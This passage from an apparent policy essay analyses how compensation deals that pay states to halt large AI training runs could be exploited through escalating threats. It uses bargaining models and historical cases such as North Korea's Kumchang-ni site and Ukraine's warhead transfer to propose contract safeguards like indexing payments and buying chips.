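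In the model, a payment may also shift the balance of power towards the aggressor, which can then make a stronger threat and demand more. If both sides value every dollar equally, the payments rise towards a limit and peace can last. If each further dollar lost hurts more than the last, the weaker country may prefer to fight at once rather than face ever larger demands.

The same thing could happen with AI compensation. Suppose resuming is worth $8 billion a year before any payment, and each dollar of annual payment adds 25 cents to that value because the recipient spends some of it on researchers and power stations. The payer would need to offer $10.7 billion a year to match the value of resuming. At 50 cents it would need to offer $16 billion, and at a full dollar no payment would be enough.

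The aggressor's position improves greatly if it can take a visible step that carries only a small risk of war. Schwarz and Sonin give the example of the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain. The French court dismissed his threat to publish them all, because doing so would have ruined d'Eon as well as embarrassed the king. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with small extracts and vague hints, and the king let him stay in England and gave him an allowance.

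A recipient could do something similar by switching on one sealed data centre. Suppose it still has only $8 billion a year to gain by resuming and wants its payment raised from $12 billion to $15 billion. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the step will make the agreement collapse and a 90% chance that the payer will give in. On average it expects $14.3 billion a year (0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 8), which is more than the $12 billion it gets without taking the step. The step would be worth taking as long as the risk of collapse stayed below about 43%. A recipient that would never carry out the full threat may well take this step.

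The payer gains $20 billion a year from the agreement after paying for it. A single step with a 10% risk of ending the agreement would cost the payer $2 billion a year on average, less than the $3 billion increase, so it should refuse if it expects only one step. But if the recipient switched on another data centre every month, with the same risk each time, the chance of collapse within a year would be 72%, and the payer would expect to lose less by giving in. In Schwarz and Sonin's model, repeated steps can win the aggressor almost everything that the victim would lose in a war.

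Such threats can also win the recipient nothing, because the model has another equilibrium in which the weaker country never pays and the aggressor never takes the risk. The outcome depends on what each side expects of the other, and the first demand probably matters most. If the payer gives in, the recipient learns that small steps work, but if the payer refuses and the recipient does nothing, the payer learns that the threat was a bluff.

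Small penalties help the payer for the same reason that small threats help the recipient. Schwarz and Sonin conclude that a manager who can impose lesser punishments as well as dismiss a worker can demand more effort than one who can only dismiss. A payer that could only end the agreement would probably ignore one reopened data centre. If the contract automatically deducted $1 billion for each reopened centre, reopening twelve would cost the recipient a full year's payment, and the payer would never have to decide whether the latest reopening justified a crisis.

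### Why payers put off paying

A payer also has a reason to delay, which makes threats more likely. Harstad (2013), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, considers a forest whose owner may cut it down and a buyer who wants it left standing. While the trees stand, the buyer has what it wants and is in no hurry to pay. But an owner who expects never to be paid will cut them down.

Neither side can therefore settle on a predictable course. If the buyer were certain to pay soon, the owner would wait for the money, and the buyer would see no need to pay. If the owner were certain to cut, the buyer would rush to pay, and the owner would wait after all. In Harstad's solution, each acts with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. Let K be the value of cutting, P the price, L the buyer's loss if the forest goes, and δ the value today of a dollar due next year. If owning the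 forest brings the buyer no further cost or benefit, the probabilities in each year are:

buyer pays: (K / (P − K)) × ((1 − δ) / δ)

owner cuts, if the buyer has not paid: (1 − δ)P / (L − δP)

Ten years' worth of the annual figures for AI gives a K of $80 billion, a P of $120 billion and an L of $320 billion. If δ is 0.95, then in any given year the payer pays with a probability of 10.5%, and an unpaid state resumes training with a probability of 2.9%. The restraint has about a 20% chance of ending before anyone pays for it. If the state raised its price to $200 billion, the payer would become less willing to pay, and that chance would rise to 68%.

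The higher price would not even benefit the state. Its expected payoff is K/δ, or about $84 billion, at either price, because the longer wait offsets the larger payment. The state would benefit from raising K, however. The forest owner in Harstad's model has a strong incentive to make cutting more profitable, such as by building logging roads, but no incentive to make the standing forest more valuable to the buyer. A government might likewise build extra data centres in order to be paid to leave them idle. An agreement can remove that incentive by counting only the chips a state had before talks began and by capping the total.

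Harstad mentions villagers in the Solomon Islands who had agreed to protect dolphins for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars from the Earth Island Institute, a conservation group. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 dolphins. A payer under contract has less freedom to delay than Harstad's buyer, since it must pay after each clean report. But it can still wait before signing, or when the recipient asks for more than the contract provides, and the recipient then has most reason to act on a threat.

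### What four governments demanded and obtained

Governments have made comparable demands over inspections, nuclear limits, migration and forests.

| Government | What it threatened or refused | What it wanted | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1999 | To keep inspectors out of a suspected nuclear site | $300 million, later one million tons of grain | A potato project and a food-for-work programme, alongside continuing food aid |
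| Iran, 2019 | To break further nuclear limits | $15 billion over four months | Nothing |
| Turkey, 2020 | To stop holding back migrants bound for Europe | More money and support over Syria | No immediate deal, but further funding later |
| Brazil, 2021 | To promise no specific cut in deforestation without money | $1 billion for one year | Nothing |

American intelligence suspected in 1998 that North Korea was building an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ni, which would have broken the Agreed Framework. North Korea wanted $300 million to let inspectors in. In February 1999 it asked for one million tons of grain instead, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*. It settled in March for an American project to improve its potato harvest and a food-for-work programme supplied by the UN. The State Department said it had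 rejected the $300 million demand, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported.

How much North Korea gained depends on whether the food aid it received counts. The US government said publicly that the aid had nothing to do with politics, but the Arms Control Association noted that officials speaking on background had clearly connected it with access to the site. At a congressional hearing later that year, *U.S. Policy Toward North Korea I* (1999), the opening speaker put American aid to North Korea for 1999 at more than $270 million. That is close to the original demand, but the country was suffering a famine and had received 500,000 tons of American food the year before, so it would probably have received much of the aid anyway.

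When the inspectors arrived in May, they found a large, unfinished and mostly empty set of tunnels. North Korea had sold access to a site with no nuclear facility in it. Its leverage came from what the Americans did not know, and a country with an unexplained building full of cooling equipment might have similar leverage over whoever is paying it to limit AI training. If the agreement requires every recipient to open any site on request in return for the regular payment, recipients have much less access to sell separately.

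Iran's threat in 2019 was closer to Schwarz and Sonin's small steps. Iran exceeded the nuclear agreement's limits one at a time and argued that each step was reversible, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. In August, France proposed a $15 billion credit line, guaranteed by Iranian oil, in exchange for full compliance (Arms Control Association's *French Proposal on Hold as Tensions Mount*). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, then said that Iran would return to the agreement only if it received the money within four months, and would otherwise keep reducing its commitments (Ynetnews' *Iran*).

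The plan needed American consent. President Trump refused to lift sanctions but said the United States might support a short-term loan, according to USIP. Nothing came of it, and Iran dropped limits on research in September and resumed enrichment at its underground plant in November.

Iran, however, wanted to replace oil income it had lost to renewed American sanctions while inspectors were still confirming its compliance. A payer who hears "pay us or we resume" cannot tell from the threat alone whether the recipient is raising its price or collecting a debt. An AI contract should separate the two by stating that a recipient may stop observing the training limit if an installment is, say, 90 days late, but not over any other complaint about money.

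Under a 2016 arrangement, the EU promised €6 billion to support the millions of Syrian refugees in Turkey, and Turkey agreed to curb crossings to Greece. In late February 2020, after an air strike killed at least 33 Turkish soldiers in Syria, Turkey announced that it would no longer stop migrants heading for Europe. Thousands went to the Greek border. Greece closed it and suspended asylum applications for a month, and the EU promised Greece up to €700 million. Turkey moved the migrants away from the border in March as the coronavirus spread.

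The EU added €485 million for refugees in Turkey that July, and its leaders backed another €3 billion the following year. Turkey's threat may have helped secure this money. But the first €6 billion was running out and the refugees were still there, so the EU would probably have renewed the funding anyway. The EU also spent money to make itself less vulnerable to the next threat, and a party paying for AI training limits could do the same by funding better monitoring.

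In April 2021, Brazil's environment minister, Ricardo Salles, asked foreign governments for $1 billion and said Brazil could use it to cut deforestation in the Amazon by 30% to 40% in a year. He would not commit to a figure without the money. The United States and Norway wanted to see results before paying, and Brazil did not get the $1 billion. Governments believed that the clearing would continue but doubted that paying would stop it, which is the weakness Volpe describes.

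None of the four got what it first demanded, though a government that expects to haggle will start high. These cases can't show how often recipients make threats, because each was included only because a government made one, which leaves out recipients that quietly took their money and complied. Iran itself was such a recipient in 2014, when it extended its interim nuclear deal without a higher monthly payment. Measuring how common threats are would require a list of every recipient that could have made one, and no such list seems to exist.

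### Leverage over a dependent recipient

A payer can also make threats, and its position may strengthen over time. By the third year, the recipient's government may have written the $12 billion into its budget, many of its best engineers may have moved abroad, and its chips will be older. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that chips wear out and become obsolete, and the coalition it proposes would deny new ones to states outside the agreement. A state that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own chip clusters.

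Under those rules, the value of resuming training might fall instead of growing. If it fell by 25% a year, it would drop from $8 billion to $4.5 billion after two years. The payer could then announce that it would pay only $5 billion a year from then on, and the recipient would do better to accept than to leave.

A payer that keeps worsening its offers may drive the recipient to quit. In a preliminary paper, *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship*, Gieczewski (2023) models a relationship in which one side makes an offer each period and the other accepts or quits. The proposer doesn't know how good the recipient's alternative is. A recipient who accepts a poor offer shows that they might accept a worse one, and if small temporary shocks also affect each decision, the offers may keep worsening until the recipient quits. In an AI agreement, the payer would then lose restraint worth $32 billion a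 year while trying to save a few billion.

A recipient that expects its payments to be cut once it depends on them will try not to become dependent. It may maintain its spare chips, keep its research teams together, and avoid spending the compensation on anything permanent. These precautions also keep its threat to resume training credible. Protecting the recipient against cuts therefore helps protect the payer against demands for more, because it gives the recipient less reason to stay ready to resume.

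### Fixing the price or indexing it

A ban on changing the price before the agreement expires would protect both sides only while it held, and two governments that can sign such a ban can also agree to drop it. Under a five-year ban, the recipient would gain nothing by asking for $15 billion, and the payer would gain nothing by offering $5 billion. But once the value of resuming training reached $12.5 billion, keeping to the ban would mean the payer giving up restraint worth $32 billion a year to save $0.5 billion, and the recipient would be right to doubt that it would do so.

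Indexing the payment to the value of resuming training would remove much of the pressure. Suppose the payment starts at $9 billion and rises by 25% a year, as that value does. It would always be 12.5% higher than what the recipient could gain by leaving. The total would be about $73.9 billion, slightly more than the cost of matching each believable threat as it came, but the payer would avoid the yearly confrontation. The payer would still owe $22 billion at the start of the fifth year, compared with $12 billion under the even schedule, so the indexed schedule would deter late violations better.

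The index must rise when training becomes more tempting, and the recipient must not be able to move it. The number of chips in the recipient's data centres would be a bad choice because it would reward the recipient for buying more. The world price of renting an hour of computing on AI chips would be better, but newer chips could lower that price even as the danger from training grew. An index would reflect the commercial temptation to train reasonably well, but it would reflect the strategic temptation badly because no published price measures what a government expects to gain from a strategic lead.

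Having several payers would make a refusal more believable. If 20 states each valued the recipient's restraint at $1.6 billion a year, none of them would fund a $3 billion increase alone, and a rule requiring all of them to approve any increase would make one very hard to arrange. But they might also fail to agree on an increase that was needed to keep the recipient from leaving, because each would hope that the others would pay.

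A promise to treat all recipients alike would work in a similar way. If ten states receive compensation and each is entitled to any increase that another obtains, giving one of them an extra $3 billion a year would cost the payer $30 billion a year. Argentina made such a promise to the creditors who accepted reduced payments after its 2001 default. If it voluntarily gave the remaining creditors better terms before the end of 2014, it would have to offer everyone the same terms. Argentina cited this clause in 2014 when it refused to settle with the holdouts. The clause made the refusal believable, but it did not spare Argentina the consequences of refusing, and the country defaulted again that July.

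### Buying the chips

All these rules leave the recipient able to resume training. The payer could instead pay it to give up that ability. Harstad calls paying for temporary forest conservation "leasing" and paying for permanent conservation "buying". In those terms, a quarterly tranche is a lease. A lease never removes the danger, because the owner can cut down the forest in any period when nobody is paying.

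The drawback of buying is that the new owner has to protect its purchase. In the 2016 version of the paper, Harstad finds that leasing is better only if the owner has a lot to gain from cutting the forest and the buyer would find it expensive to protect. A foreign buyer would have to guard a distant forest against illegal loggers forever. Chips are easier to deal with, because the payer can ship them out of the country or crush them.

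Buying a million H100s from the recipient would cost the payer about $31 billion. If giving them up halved the value of resuming training, the payer might be able to halve the annual payment from $12 billion to $6 billion, saving $30 billion over five years, nearly the price of the chips. The recipient's threat would also be weaker until it could replace the chips. But the recipient would lose the permitted uses of those chips as well, so it would want more than the purchase price. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests giving members access to the coalition's own monitored data centres, which might cover much of that loss.

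Ukraine sold a much more dangerous capability in this way. It inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In January 1994, Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed a statement under which Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months. Over the same period, Russia would supply Ukraine's power reactors with fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and the United States would advance Russia $60 million towards the cost. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

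The exchange worked because both sides delivered in matching instalments, and neither could take back what it had handed over. Russia, the United States and Britain also promised Ukraine in December 1994 that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. By then Ukraine had long since used the reactor fuel and had no warheads to withhold. A government that is considering giving up its chips will know this history and should ask for full payment as each shipment leaves, because if it accepted a promise of protection or of profits from future AI, it would have nothing left to withhold if the promise were broken.

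The payer cannot buy everything a recipient could use to resume training. The recipient's engineers keep their knowledge, and the recipient may have hidden some chips or model weights.

Offering compensation early also helps. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, recommends that the United States offer political, economic and military aid to allies that agree never to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. He expects such offers to succeed only before a country has built the facilities, because afterwards it has too much to give up. They might work for Saudi Arabia or Jordan, but probably not for Japan or South Korea. He also warns of moral hazard, because other countries may show interest in the technology to get an offer.

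For AI, this suggests approaching countries that are still planning their first large data centres. Buying out the United States or China is unlikely to work, because their AI industries are far more mature than any programme Volpe thinks money could end.

### Paying in chips

Under some proposals for a deal with China, Washington would loosen its export controls on advanced chips and Beijing would commit to stronger AI safety measures. Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States should reject any such "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. He wrote the article just before a summit in Beijing.

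Singer describes how export controls derailed the first official AI talks between the United States and China, in Geneva in 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the controls lifted. He would limit the next talks to risks that both countries already want to reduce, starting with how to test models, and he considers a grand bargain on AI unrealistic and undesirable. If both governments gain from safer models, neither should have to pay the other to discuss them.

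Singer does not set out the case against trading chips in detail, but the effect of chips on the recipient's leverage supports his position. Chips are the form of compensation most likely to raise the value of resuming training by as much as the payer spends. If they do, no payment would be large enough to remove the incentive to resume. At $12 billion a year, a payer could supply about 387,000 H100s annually, which could reach MIRI's ceiling in under an hour and a half running at half speed. The recipient would keep the chips after the agreement ended, so each year's payment would make its threat to resume more believable.

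A defender of the trade could reply that Washington already lets Chinese companies buy H200s under licence without a safety commitment, so it might as well ask for something in return. This is a fair objection to the current policy, but it applies only to chips that the United States would sell anyway. Any further chips would add to what China could do if it left the agreement.

Computing can still be part of the payment if the payer keeps control of it. The recipient could rent time in the coalition's monitored data centres, or receive chips whose licences expire every three months. A hospital or weather service in the recipient country would get the same use from either. If the government then announced that it was resuming training, it would have to use the chips it already owned.
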